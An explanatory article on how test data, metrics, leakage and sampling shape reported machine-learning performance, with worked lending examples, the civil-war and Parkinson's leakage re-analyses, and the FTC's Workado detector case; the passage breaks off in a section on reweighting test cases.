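# Performance transparency: how test data, metrics and sampling shape the measured quality of a deployed model

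## What a performance claim contains

Organisations use machine learning models, which are programs that learn their rules from examples, to screen loan applications, read X-rays and match faces. They usually justify that use with a score, such as being right 98% of the time. A performance claim states that a system reaches a certain score on a certain task for certain cases, but people tend to quote only the score. The textbook chapter *Datasets* argues that nobody can call the sentence "the state of the art accuracy for image classification is 95%" true or false, because the figure depends so much on which images are chosen.

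Performance transparency means disclosing a system's score along with the method, data and measures the developer used to test it against its goal. The term comes from *Transparency as design publicity* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2020), a philosophy paper that makes it one part of a wider account of what the public needs to know to judge whether an algorithm's decisions are justified.

### The stadium gate

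Loi and colleagues explain their scheme with an invented case in which a stadium's owners are deciding whether to install face recognition at the entrance to keep terrorists out.

Value transparency means that the owners and the vendor say what the system is for, which is preventing an attack in a crowded place. They also say that it should be reliable and fair and should not hold up the crowd too much. The people who designed the system and the people who install it should have the same goals for it. Loi and colleagues see a problem for accountability where those goals differ.

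A goal then has to be turned into something a computer can measure, and there is usually more than one way to do this. An airline that wants to predict which customers it is losing can count a customer as lost after a year without revenue, or only after a year with neither revenue nor flights. Passengers who flew only on free promotional tickets that year would count as lost under the first definition but not the second. Translation transparency means publishing such choices and the reasons for them. The stadium vendor would explain that its system extracts features from each face at the gate and compares them with a database of pictures of terrorists. It would also have to disclose that it considers letting in one terrorist exactly as bad as turning away one innocent spectator, and therefore trains the system for accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct. Terrorists are so rare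 in a crowd, however, that a system that stopped nobody would score close to 100%. The vendor measures fairness as equality of error rates across race and gender groups.

Performance transparency follows. Loi and colleagues define it as "indicating the logic with which the algorithm has been tested", together with the results. From the stadium vendor they ask for:

- results on measures that fit the translation, here accuracy and, for each group, the rates of false positives (innocent people stopped) and false negatives (terrorists let through);
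- the type of data from which the system learned, and whether anyone checked them for bias, such as a shortage of faces from one ethnic group;
- how confident the human coders were when they classified the training pictures;
- the conditions in which the system works better, for instance with pictures of men, in good light or at high resolution;
- how the developer divided the data between training and testing;
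- whether the test took place in the setting that supplied the training data or in a different one.

Information about the test setting matters because a model that does well on hospital data from Brazil may do badly in Japan. A reader who knows where the test data came from can anticipate that limit.

Under consistency transparency, the operator proves that a system in operation applies the same rule to everyone. Loi and colleagues cite technical work by Kroll and others which argues that operators can prove this even when the rule is too complex for anyone to read. A vendor that retrains its model every month changes the rule and has to announce the change.

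Full disclosure of all four elements would give critics something specific to criticize, but it would not make the stadium's system a good one. Security experts may argue that missing a terrorist is far worse than delaying a spectator, ethicists may deny that fairness at a stadium gate means equal error rates, and campaigners may point to racial bias in how governments compile databases of terrorist faces. Loi and colleagues, who call the four elements together "design publicity", want this kind of criticism and expect the justification of any system to remain imperfect and open to revision.

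### Training, validation and test data

The vendor has to disclose how the data were divided, usually into three parts. Training data are the examples from which the model learns, such as past loan applications and the outcome of each loan. Developers compare several versions of the model on validation data and keep the best one. They use held-out test data in neither step, only to estimate how well the finished model will do on new cases. Some authors swap the names "validation" and "test", so it is safer to check how a developer used a dataset than to rely on its name.

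Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes the convention as the one simple trick the field depends on: anything is allowed on the training set, and models are ranked on the test set. That freedom in training is acceptable only because testing is disciplined. A high score on the training data is little evidence of how a model will perform on new cases, since the model can memorize the training cases. For example, a lender's "model" could be a list of its 1,000 past borrowers and their outcomes. It would be correct for every borrower on the list but could not make a prediction for applicant 1,001.

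Flexible models can come close to such a list without anyone intending it. The textbook chapter *Generalization* considers models so expressive that they can fit any labels, even random ones. Suppose the lender tosses a coin for each of its 1,000 borrowers and records heads as "repaid". A sufficiently flexible model reproduces all 1,000 tosses, which gives it a training accuracy of 100%, but it will be right only about half the time on the next 1,000. A model that had found a real pattern in real repayments might also reach 100%, so training accuracy alone can't distinguish the two.

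Researchers call this failure overfitting, which means that the model has fitted accidents of its examples that do not recur. *Testing for Overfitting* (2023) points out that a poor training score reveals a model too crude for its task, but the developer needs separate cases to detect an overfitted one. Duda and Hart's 1973 textbook, quoted in *Datasets*, already named "testing on the training data" as a mistake of early work in pattern recognition, when researchers often had very few samples and used the same ones for both training and testing. Validation scores are also too high, though less so, because the developer chose that version of the model for scoring well on those cases, and some of its success there will have been luck.

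### Several scores from one table

Suppose a lender tests a finished model on 1,000 held-out loans from its own records, 100 of which ended in default. The model flags an application when it predicts default, and the lender plans to refuse flagged applications. Default is therefore the "positive" case, as disease is in a medical test.

| | Borrower defaulted | Borrower repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
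| Model flagged | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Model did not flag | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The prevalence, the share of all cases that are positive, is 100/1,000 or 10%. Four common measures come from the same cells:

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all cases the model gets right | (60 + 810) / 1,000 | 87% |
| Sensitivity (recall) | share of defaulters the model flags | 60 / 100 | 60% |
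| Specificity | share of repayers the model leaves unflagged | 810 / 900 | 90% |
| Positive predictive value, PPV (precision) | share of flagged applicants who default | 60 / 150 | 40% |

The vendor could print 90% in its brochure and a consumer group could print 40% in its complaint, and both figures would be arithmetically correct. In the stadium example, the false-positive rate is 100% minus specificity, or 10%, and the false-negative rate is 100% minus sensitivity, or 40%.

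Most models give each case a score, and somebody then picks the threshold above which the system flags it. A different threshold would have changed the counts in the table. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two defaulters score 0.7 and 0.4 and two repayers score 0.5 and 0.2, the defaulter scores higher in three of the four defaulter-repayer pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among applicants to whom a well-calibrated model assigns a 20% risk of default, about 20% default. A model can rank cases well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Halving all of a well-calibrated model's predicted probabilities leaves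 the ranking and the AUROC unchanged, but the model then understates every risk by half.

### Scores and the single decision

The table includes 90 borrowers who repaid but whom the lender would have refused on the model's advice. A person in that position will want a reason, and none of the measures above provides one. The PPV of 40% means that 60% of the refusals are mistaken, but it does not show which ones.

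Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a way to state the reason for a decision. A counterfactual explanation names a change in the applicant's circumstances that would have changed the result. For example, the lender refused you at an income of £30,000 but would have accepted you at £45,000. Nobody has to understand how the model works internally to produce such an explanation. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change before they apply again.

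Loi and colleagues accept that explaining a single decision can be useful to an individual, but they deny that it can justify the lender's practice. The applicant learns that income decided the outcome but has to assume that it should have. Some serious faults do not show up in a single case. If postcode stands in for race, the postcode will appear in the explanation, but only a comparison of results across many applicants will show that one group fares worse. An explanation can also suggest a fault where there is none. It may show that the decision would have been different for an applicant of another race, when the developer had included race to even out the error rates.

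Predictions about people will often be wrong, because the information needed for perfect prediction does not exist, is too expensive, or would be improper for a lender to collect. Loi and colleagues hold that even the wrong decisions are justified, provided that the model serves a justifiable goal to a justifiable degree and the lender applies it consistently. They draw on the political philosopher John Rawls, who judged institutions by the results they tend to produce and accepted as just any distribution that came from a just institution run impartially. Suppose a hospital allots a scarce treatment by lottery, but the person in charge gives it to the head physician's son without a draw. That exception is arbitrary, and if the hospital made it for everyone who asked, the lottery could no longer ration the treatment.

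Other philosophers hold similar views. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The right to Explanation*, argues that the usual reasons for wanting explanations require something difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging those systems by their outcomes. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, deny that people have a general right to an explanation. They grant that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right.

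Even a rare error matters to the person it affects. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) bases the right on "informed self-advocacy", the ability to put one's case to those in power, to adapt to their rules and to have their mistakes corrected. One of its examples is IMPACT, a model for evaluating teachers that the city of Washington introduced in 2009 and used in deciding whom to dismiss. Teachers could find no one to explain why they had lost their jobs, and a report of the model's overall accuracy would not have helped any of them to show an error. However, Vredenburgh would mainly require institutions to explain their rules and the reasons for them, which is closer to design publicity than her title suggests.

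European law tends to favour the applicant. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit score. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the customer is entitled to an explanation, and that it may be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a further right to explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. For consumer credit, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that the lender's staff should give the applicant the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual terms, in a chain of argument the applicant can follow, instead of a technical account of the model.

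However, counterfactuals may help the applicant less than their advocates hoped. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, prove that when a counterfactual conflicts with a sound intuition, such as "people this similar should get the same answer", it follows only that the model errs somewhere near the applicant's case. The decision about her may still be right. To overturn it, she needs other evidence, for example that the lender used false data, such as a court judgment against someone with the same name, or that the model ignored a fact about her that outweighs the rest.

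Developers can often train many models that do about equally well on held-out data but decide individual cases differently, so two lenders could both publish an accuracy of 87% and give the same applicant opposite answers. Such disagreement is also evidence of possible error. Suppose 70 out of 100 such models refuse an applicant and 30 accept her. Whichever decision her data warrant, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her. Unless the lender has grounds for preferring the model it picked, the chance that it picked a wrong one is at least 30%.

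The procedural argument is therefore strongest for mistakes that nobody could have avoided with the information available. It does not seem to cover a loan refusal based on someone else's court record, because a lender that treats false data consistently is still wrong. Loi and colleagues say that their account has a different purpose from explanations of single decisions. Ganapini (2021), in a summary also headed *Transparency as design publicity*, recommended keeping counterfactual explanations alongside it to check whether something has gone wrong, and nothing in Loi and colleagues' argument rules this out.

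### From goal to use

If the procedural argument holds even for the unavoidable mistakes, the published score helps to justify decisions that are wrong about the people they affect. Whether it can do so depends on a chain of choices and events: the goal, label, sample, split, metric, result and use.

The lender wants to lend to people who will repay. To score the model, it needs a label, the recorded answer against which each prediction is checked. It might count a loan as a default if any payment is more than 90 days late. With a 30-day cutoff, some borrowers would move from one column of the table to the other, even though the model's predictions stayed the same. The 1,000 loans are a sample meant to represent the target population, the people who will apply next year. But the sample includes only applicants the lender accepted, while next year's applicants will include people it would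 have turned away. Whether the test cases were new to the model depends on how the data was split between training and testing. Whether the reported result is 90% or 40% depends on the metric, and either figure would be a little different on another 1,000 loans. Once the model is in use, loan officers may overrule it, and a recession may change who repays.

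## Keeping test data apart from training data

The lender tested its model on 1,000 loans that it had kept out of training. Suppose many of its customers borrow more than once. If the lender randomly splits its loan records into a training set and a test set, a customer with five loans will probably have some in each. The model can learn that she always repays and correctly predict her loans in the test set, without learning anything that would help it predict whether a new customer will repay. This does little harm if next year's applicants are the same people coming back, but the test score will be too high if they are new customers.

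The test cases should therefore relate to the training cases in the same way as future cases will. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, advise developers to decide first what will be new to the model in use: another recording from a known patient, a new patient, a new hospital or a new device. The developer then keeps whole units of that kind, such as all the data from one hospital, out of training. Developers can fairly test a phone's voice lock on new recordings of its owner, but they need to test a diagnostic tool for the public on people whose data was not used in training.

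Leakage occurs when a model has access to information during development or testing that it would not have when used on new cases. It usually makes the score too high.

### How information leaks

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collects reviews in which researchers reported leakage errors in their own fields, and sorts the errors into eight types.

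The most basic error is to score the model on its training data, with no test set. In 2023, Akay and colleagues still found this error in 27 of 65 medical papers, according to the list of reviews on Kapoor and Narayanan's project page at Princeton University, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*.

Other developers hold out a test set only after preparing all the data together. Suppose the lender has 900 repayments and 100 defaults among its 1,000 loans, and copies the defaults until there are also 900 of them. If it then splits the data, almost every default in the test set will have a copy in the training set. Accidental duplicates have the same effect. In a collection of skin photographs from several sources, the same picture may appear twice under different file names. In 2024, Abhishek and colleagues reported duplicates on both sides of the split in dermatology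 research.

Choosing features using all the data is harder to recognise as an error. With 60 people, half of them labelled "ill" at random, and 10,000 measurements of pure noise, the measurement that best fits the labels will have a correlation of about 0.5 with them by chance. A developer who picks the best few measurements using all 60 people, and only then sets some people aside for testing, has picked measurements that fit the test people too. Baygin and colleagues constructed a teaching example along these lines. They scored it by cross-validation, which splits the data into, say, ten parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the other nine. Accuracy was 93.3% when they chose the features before the split and 51.7% when they chose them using only the training parts.

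A feature can also reveal the outcome that the model is supposed to predict. Filho and colleagues criticised a model that predicted high blood pressure because its features included whether the patient took drugs for it. That information does not exist yet for a new patient, and a doctor who already has it does not need the prediction.

Training a model on newer data than it is tested on causes a similar problem. If the lender trains its model on loans from 2009 and tests it on loans from 2007, the model has already learned which kinds of borrower the financial crisis ruined, which nobody knew when the lender made the 2007 loans. Tu and colleagues found this type of error in 11 of the 58 software-engineering papers they reviewed.

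Finally, the same person may be in both the training and test data, like the lender's repeat customers. Oner and colleagues found this in a study that predicted gene mutations from tissue images. The study's claim was about new patients, but its test images came from patients who had also supplied training images. Unlike earlier authors, Kapoor and Narayanan also count an unrepresentative test set as leakage.

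In their 2023 paper, Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. By May 2024, their list on the Princeton University page covered 648 papers in 30 fields, based on 41 reviews. These counts are not error rates, because Kapoor and Narayanan looked for reviews that had found errors, and some of those reviews criticise a single paper. They regard their count as a lower bound, since most reviewers read the papers but not the code. Reviewers who went through a whole body of work sometimes found problems in a very high share of the papers. In law, Medvedeva and colleagues found pitfalls in 156 of 171.

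### Forty people and four hundred recordings

A hypothetical study shows how large the effect of repeated measurements can be. Forty people, 20 with a disease and 20 without, each give ten voice recordings. The features describe each voice well enough to identify the speaker but are unrelated to the disease.

A developer assigns 320 of the 400 recordings at random to training and the other 80 to testing. On average, eight of each person's ten recordings go into training. The chance that at least one of the forty people has no recordings in the training data is about three in a million. A flexible model can therefore score close to 100% by matching each test recording to a voice from its training data and repeating that person's diagnosis.

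Now the developer splits the data by person, with 32 people for training and eight for testing. The model was not trained on the eight test voices, and a voice contains no information about the disease, so on average the model is right half the time. The data and the learning method are the same as before, but only the 50% figure describes how accurate the model would be for new patients.

Repeating the first test does not expose the problem. The developer could draw a hundred random splits of the recordings and get nearly 100% every time, and this consistency would look reassuring.

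*Learning Under Extreme Data Scarcity* (Rahman, 2026) reports a real study with the same number of people, using brain scans from 20 people with early signs of Parkinson's disease and 20 healthy people, cut into several thousand two-dimensional images. The networks reached nearly 100% accuracy when Rahman split the images at random, but between 60% and 81% when he split them by person. Even that range is uncertain, because each test set contained only four people and Rahman redrew the split several times to find the most favourable one.

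### Predicting civil wars

Leakage can also make one method look better than another. Political scientists used to study civil wars mainly with logistic regression, which gives each feature a single weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. Several papers then reported that more complex models predicted civil wars far better. Kapoor and Narayanan searched for papers on predicting civil war and found 12 that tested a model on separate data and shared their complete code and data. Four contained leakage: Muchlinski and colleagues (2016), Colaresi and Mahmood (2017), Wang (2019) and Kaufman and colleagues (2019). These were the only four that claimed complex models outperformed logistic regression.

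The scores below come from the appendix to an earlier version of the study, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022). They are AUROCs, except for those from Kaufman and colleagues, who reported accuracy. Correction sometimes changes which model of each kind scores best.

| Paper | Error | Best complex model, reported → corrected | Best logistic regression, reported → corrected |
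|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | Filled gaps in training and test data together | 0.94 → 0.64 | 0.90 → 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | Reused a dataset with gaps filled in this way | 0.91 → 0.75 | 0.77 → 0.79 |
| Wang | Reused the same dataset | 0.94 → 0.82 | 0.80 → 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Used features that gave the answer away | 99.0% → 97.4% | 98.7% → 97.2% |

Muchlinski and colleagues used a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. They filled gaps in their data with an algorithm that estimates missing values from the values present. They ran it on the training and test data together and included the outcome, war or peace, among its inputs. In the test data, over 95% of the values were missing, and 70 of the 90 features had no values at all. Almost all the model's information about a test case was therefore an estimate that depended on whether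 war had broken out.

One feature, the share of agricultural exports in a country's economy, shows the effect. In the original data, the values for war and peace overlapped heavily, but among the filled-in values they separated completely, with the peaceful cases in a narrow band. A random forest can learn that peace lies within a narrow band, but logistic regression can't, because with one weight per feature its prediction can only rise or only fall as the feature grows. The error therefore helped the complex model more than the simple ones.

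When Kapoor and Narayanan filled the gaps using the training data alone, the random forest dropped below the best logistic regression. The exact size of the drop is uncertain, partly because the test data included only 19 outbreaks of war. They also had to use a different algorithm to fill the gaps, since the original cannot fill a feature that has no values in the test data, and this may account for part of the drop. Kapoor and Narayanan do not recommend testing anything on data with so many gaps.

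Colaresi and Mahmood reused the filled-in training data that Muchlinski and colleagues had published, and so did Wang. Far fewer values were missing in this data, about 17%, and performance dropped less after correction. In Colaresi and Mahmood's corrected results, a logistic regression from 2003 outperformed both random forests. In Wang's, the lead of the best complex model shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. Wang had also used cross-validation, which mixes earlier and later years. When Kapoor and Narayanan trained the models on the years before 1988 and tested them on the rest, the best complex model scored 0.77 and the best logistic regression 0.80.

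Kaufman and colleagues predicted whether a country was at war in a given year. Their features included other researchers' records of the wars in progress and the estimated duration of the war, which exists only if there is a war. Without these features, none of the models beat the very simple rule of predicting that a country is at war this year if it was at war last year, which is right 97.5% of the time.

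Complex models may still turn out to be better at predicting civil wars, but after the re-analysis, these four papers no longer provide evidence that they are.

### The Parkinson's audit

Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026) introduced leakage on purpose in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, whereas the errors in the civil-war papers were accidental and correcting them sometimes meant changing other things as well. They scored the same type of model twice on each of three public Parkinson's disease datasets, first with a test procedure common in the field and then with a strict one. Their main model was a form of regression that shrinks the weights of unhelpful features towards zero.

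The voice dataset contains 195 recordings from 32 people, 24 of them with the disease. The AUROC was 0.892 when the recordings were split at random and 0.780 when they were split by person, but the two procedures also differed in other ways, such as the number of splits and the weight given to the smaller group. In a second comparison, Datta and Miranda Soberanis changed only the grouping, and the AUROC fell from 0.892 to 0.693, which is still above chance. The 95% confidence interval for this drop of 0.20 is wide, from 0.09 to 0.33, because there were so few people.

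In the telemonitoring dataset, 42 patients recorded their voices at home, about 140 times each, and the task was to predict a disease severity score. Performance was measured by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than predicting the average for everyone. R² was 0.105 when the recordings were split at random and −0.037 when they were split by person, so for a new patient the model was slightly worse than predicting the average. Under the split by person, most of its predictions depended on age, which differs between patients but not within one patient's series of recordings. Datta and Miranda Soberanis conclude that the model's apparent skill came largely from recognising patients.

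Choosing features before cross-validation inflated the score most. The blood dataset has one sample from each of 59 people, with 22,277 measurements of gene activity per sample. Datta and Miranda Soberanis used the whole dataset to pick the 50 measurements that best separated patients from healthy people, then cross-validated, and got an AUROC of 0.998. The AUROC was only 0.711 when they picked the measurements again in each round of cross-validation, using only that round's training data.

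Random forests did not close the gap on either set of recordings, so an overly simple model does not seem to explain the lower scores.

They also tried choosing measurements without using the diagnoses, by keeping those that varied most between people. Doing this on the whole dataset did not raise the score, and they conclude that only a choice that uses the diagnoses is dangerous. This part of the evidence is weaker because the model was at chance level under both procedures, and with 1,000 measurements all its weights had shrunk to zero. A model with only zero weights ignores its inputs, so the way they were chosen cannot inflate its score. *bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026), a paper on software for detecting leakage, cites work by Moscovich and Rosset which found that preparing the data without the labels can bias cross-validation too.

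### Remedies and their costs

Splitting by person needs no more computing than splitting by recording. The cost is that the developer has to admit how little data there is. Baygin and colleagues give an approximation for the number of independent cases that a set of repeated measurements is worth:

N_eff ≈ N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of recordings, m the number per person, and ρ the correlation between recordings of the same person. In the forty-person example, N is 400 and m is 10. If a person's recordings are all alike, ρ is 1 and the 400 recordings carry as much information as 40 independent ones. If ρ is 0.6, they carry as much as about 63. Small groups also make it hard to keep both classes in every test part. The voice dataset had only eight healthy people, so some test parts contained just one or two of them, and the score for such a part can vary widely.

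The software can also be misleading. Datta and Miranda Soberanis wanted to repeat the split by person ten times with different groups, so they shuffled the rows before each repetition. The standard function in scikit-learn, a popular programming library, produced the same groups every time despite the shuffling, and they had to use a different function.

In a split by time, the developer trains the model on earlier cases and tests it on later ones. The most recent cases, which probably resemble future cases most, are then unavailable for training. The developer can retrain on all the cases afterwards, but the retrained model has no test score of its own.

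Splitting by site keeps a whole hospital or laboratory out of training, so a model cannot score well by recognising the equipment or the place. The Parkinson's blood data carried this risk, because file names suggested that the samples came from two rounds of recruitment, one of which consisted of 22 patients and one healthy person. Even among patients alone, gene activity could distinguish the two rounds with an AUROC of 0.906, so a model could have used the round as a clue to the diagnosis. Datta and Miranda Soberanis therefore repeated the test on 18 patients and 18 healthy people from the other round, and a random forest still reached 0.838. Most developers have few sites to split, however, and even ten thousand images from three hospitals provide only three tests of how the model does in a new hospital.

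To prepare the data inside the training part, the developer splits the data first. Every step that learns from data, such as filling gaps, rescaling or choosing features, then uses only the training cases, and the developer applies the result unchanged to the test cases. In cross-validation, the developer repeats these steps for every part. This usually takes little extra computing, but it is easy to get wrong. The developer can still use steps that improve the model. On the blood data, the main model was at chance level until Datta and Miranda Soberanis chose measurements by their link with the diagnosis, and it reached 0.71 to 0.80 when they did so inside the training parts.

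Developers can use nested cross-validation when they have too few cases to set aside separate validation data. If they choose the best of several versions by cross-validation and report its score from that same cross-validation, the score is too high, for the same reason that validation scores are. Nesting puts one cross-validation inside another. The inner one chooses a version using only the outer training part, and the outer test part then scores that version. This takes much more computing. With ten outer parts, five inner parts and 20 versions, the developer trains 10 × (5 × 20 + 1) = 1,010 models, instead of the ten needed to cross-validate a single version. At five seconds each, that takes 1.4 hours. Trying every combination of five settings with four values each makes 1,024 versions and 51,210 models, which is too many to train if each is a large neural network.

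A locked test set is a set of cases that nobody looks at until the model and its threshold are final. It is simple and needs only one round of testing, but developers cannot use those cases to build the model, which is a serious loss for a team with only 59 blood samples. It also works only once, because if a developer sees the score and then changes the model, the test set becomes validation data.

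Developers can check for leakage by shuffling the labels and rerunning the whole procedure, from data preparation to the final score. Shuffling leaves nothing to learn, so a score well above chance points to leakage. When the data are grouped, as in the forty-person example, the developer has to shuffle the diagnoses among the forty people, so that all of a person's recordings still share one diagnosis. The random split of recordings then still scores close to 100%, which exposes the leak. Shuffling the diagnoses among the 400 recordings would hide the leak, because it would break the link between voice and diagnosis and the score would drop to about 50%.

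### Why readers rarely see leakage

A paper might state that its authors "randomly assigned 80% of the data to training and 20% to testing", which would be true of either split in the forty-person example. "We filled in missing values" is also true whether the authors did so before or after the split.

According to Kapoor and Narayanan, no reader could have found the civil-war errors from the papers alone. Muchlinski and colleagues had not reported that 95% of their test values were missing. Two published critiques overlooked how the team had filled in those values, and the team overlooked it too when revising its code in reply. One of the critiques, by Wang, reused the dataset and so repeated the error.

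Occasionally a paper's text contains enough detail to show that the test and training data overlap. Varga (2026), in *On the Evaluation Protocol of "Gesture Recognition for UAV-Based Rescue Operation"*, examined a system meant to let drones recognise the gestures of people in need of rescue. Its developers filmed six people, randomly assigned 90% of the video frames to training and 10% to testing, and reported an accuracy above 99%. Six people cannot be split 90/10, so the same people must have appeared in both sets. On a rescue mission, a drone will mostly encounter people who were not in its training data. Varga's argument proves the overlap, but it cannot be used to calculate how well the system would perform on new people.

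Kapoor and Narayanan want developers to supply the missing details in a model info sheet, a form with 21 questions to accompany any scientific claim that rests on a model's performance. The answers should add up to three arguments:

- that the test data had no contact with the training data at any step, including the filling of gaps, the choice of features and the handling of duplicates;
- that every feature is legitimate, meaning that the model may properly use it for the prediction in question;
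- that the test cases come from the population the claim is about, and, if the claim is about the future, that they are later than the training cases.

The developer in the forty-person example would have to explain how the split handled several recordings from one person, and a reviewer would notice that it did not account for them. The form requires reasons because developers in most of the cases above could easily have ticked a box marked "separate test set".

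Kapoor and Narayanan tried the form on the four civil-war papers and report that it would have exposed every error. This was not a hard test, because they had designed the form and already knew the errors. They acknowledge that developers can fill in the form wrongly, that a wrong answer may give reviewers false confidence, and that authors and reviewers without machine-learning experience may miss a subtle leak. Checking the answers requires the code and the data. Kapoor and Narayanan had to exclude three of the 15 civil-war papers that otherwise qualified for the re-analysis because their code and data were not both fully available.

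## Which cases are in the test set

A developer can keep the test data completely separate from the training data and still publish a misleading score, because the score only applies to cases like those in the test set.

Suppose a model is right on 95% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones. If 90% of the test cases are easy, its accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%. If only half of them are easy, its accuracy is 82.5%. In general, if cases of kind k make up a share s_k of the test set and the model is right on a share a_k of them, then

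accuracy = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + s_K a_K

Overall accuracy is therefore a weighted average, and the weights, which depend on the test set, can determine which of two models scores higher. Another model that is right on 90% of the easy cases and 85% of the hard ones would score 89.5% on the first test set, three points below the first model, and 87.5% on the second, five points above it.

Sensitivity and specificity are also weighted averages, but sensitivity weights each kind of case by its share of the positive cases, and specificity by its share of the negative cases. The AUROC compares positive cases with negative cases of other kinds as well as their own, so the AUROCs of the separate kinds are not enough to calculate it.

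If the developer publishes the accuracy for each kind of case, readers can weight those figures by their own mix of cases. A hospital that expects 80% of its cases to be hard can work out that the first model will be right about 75% of the time.

### How test sets become unrepresentative

Sampling bias is a systematic difference between the test cases and the target population. It often arises because developers test on data that is easy to get, such as a lender's records of the loans it granted.

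Many test sets come from a single site. Kapoor and Narayanan cite work by Zech and colleagues in which models trained to predict pneumonia from one hospital's medical images did not generalize to another's, because the hospitals produced their images in subtly different ways. A test set from the first hospital, however large, could not have revealed this.

Researchers also remove difficult cases. Bone and colleagues criticised a study that used machine learning to predict autism because it left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. Suppose a study has 400 children, 80 of them borderline, and a model is right on 95% of the clear cases and 70% of the borderline ones. Its accuracy is 90% on all the children, but 95% if the researchers drop the borderline cases. They may have a good reason to drop them, such as doubt about the correct diagnosis, but a clinic using the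 model would still have to assess such children.

A group with few members in the test set has little effect on the overall score. If a group makes up 2% of the cases, a model that is wrong about every one of them loses at most two percentage points. Scoring the group separately would expose the problem, but if the test set includes only 20 of its members, each error moves that score by five points, which makes it unreliable. Developers can include extra members of small groups to measure them more reliably, but the overall score then reflects the mix they chose, and they must adjust it before applying it to the population.

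### A detector tested on academic text

Workado sold a program that was supposed to detect whether a person or an AI system had written a text. The company advertised an accuracy of 98.3% and said that the program had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. Its customers were mainly marketers, students and other writers.

In August 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, issued a complaint titled *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*. According to the complaint, Workado did not build or train the model behind its detector of AI-generated text. Students in Norway developed the model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online under a name that identified it as a detector for academic text. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, then tested it on academic text, non-academic text and a mixture of the two,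 and published the results. Workado ran no tests of its own and advertised the result for academic text.

| Figure | Measure | Texts tested |
|---|---|---|
| 98.3% | Accuracy | Academic |
| 74.5% | Accuracy (best result) | Non-academic, by people and by AI |
| 53.2% | Sensitivity: share of AI-written texts detected | Non-academic, by AI |

The students had kept their training data out of the test, so 98.3% may well be a sound estimate for research abstracts, but it was the wrong figure for marketing copy. Workado also advertised the detector for text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4, although the students had used only ChatGPT to generate their training texts.

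When the FTC announced the proposed settlement in April 2025, its press release mistakenly gave 53% as the "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content. In the complaint, that figure is the sensitivity. The difference matters to anyone worried about false accusations. If the non-academic test set was half human and half AI-written, overall accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. A sensitivity of 53.2% and an accuracy of 74.5% would then imply a specificity of 95.8%, provided both figures came from the same test. The detector would have wrongly flagged about 4% of human texts, whereas a coin toss would flag half of them. An FTC official said in the press release that the product did no better than a coin toss. The figures support only the complaint's narrower comparison, that the program did barely better than a coin toss for a marketer who only wants to know whether AI-written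 copy will be detected.

The complaint's statements are allegations, and because Workado settled, no court ruled on them. The FTC approved the final order 3–0. Workado may make claims about the effectiveness of any AI content detector only if the claims are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them at the time. It must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and submit a compliance report after one year and in each of the following three years.

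EPIC (2025), a privacy research group in Washington, had also asked the FTC to require independent testing of Workado's algorithms. The FTC did not list this requirement when it announced the final order. Independent testing alone would not have prevented the problem, since the students were independent of Workado and had already published the lower scores. Workado needed a test on the kind of text its customers submitted.

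### Three ways the population can differ

The population can differ from the test set in the inputs x (what the model is given about each case), in the prevalence of each right answer y, or in the relation between x and y. The example of the lender's model illustrates how each difference affects a score.

In covariate shift, or a change in inputs, the lender gets a different mix of applicants, perhaps with more people under 25, but applicants with the same details repay as often as before. In symbols, p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same. The model's accuracy for each kind of applicant is unchanged, so its overall accuracy can change only because each kind makes up a different share of the applicants.

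When only the prevalence changes, p(y) changes but p(x | y) stays the same. In the lender's case, the share of defaulters rises, but defaulters as a group look the same as before, and so do repayers. The model's sensitivity therefore stays at 60% and its specificity at 90%. If the prevalence doubles from 10% to 20%, accuracy falls from 87% to 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 90% = 84%, but the PPV, the share of flagged applicants who are defaulters, rises from 40% to 60%.

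The third change, often called concept shift, is in p(y | x). In a recession, some applicants who would have repaid a year earlier will default, even with the same income, job and debts. The outcomes recorded in the old test set no longer hold for similar applicants, so no calculation on that test set alone can show how well the model now works.

The lender can compare this year's applications with its test cases as soon as the applications arrive, but it has to wait for loans to run before it can tell whether people with the same details still repay as often. The two kinds of change tend to happen together, since a recession affects both who applies for a loan and who repays it. Both can continue after the model is released.

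### Reweighting the test cases

If only the inputs have changed, the developer can estimate accuracy in use from the old test results by giving each test case the weight

w(x) = p_use(x) / p_test(x)

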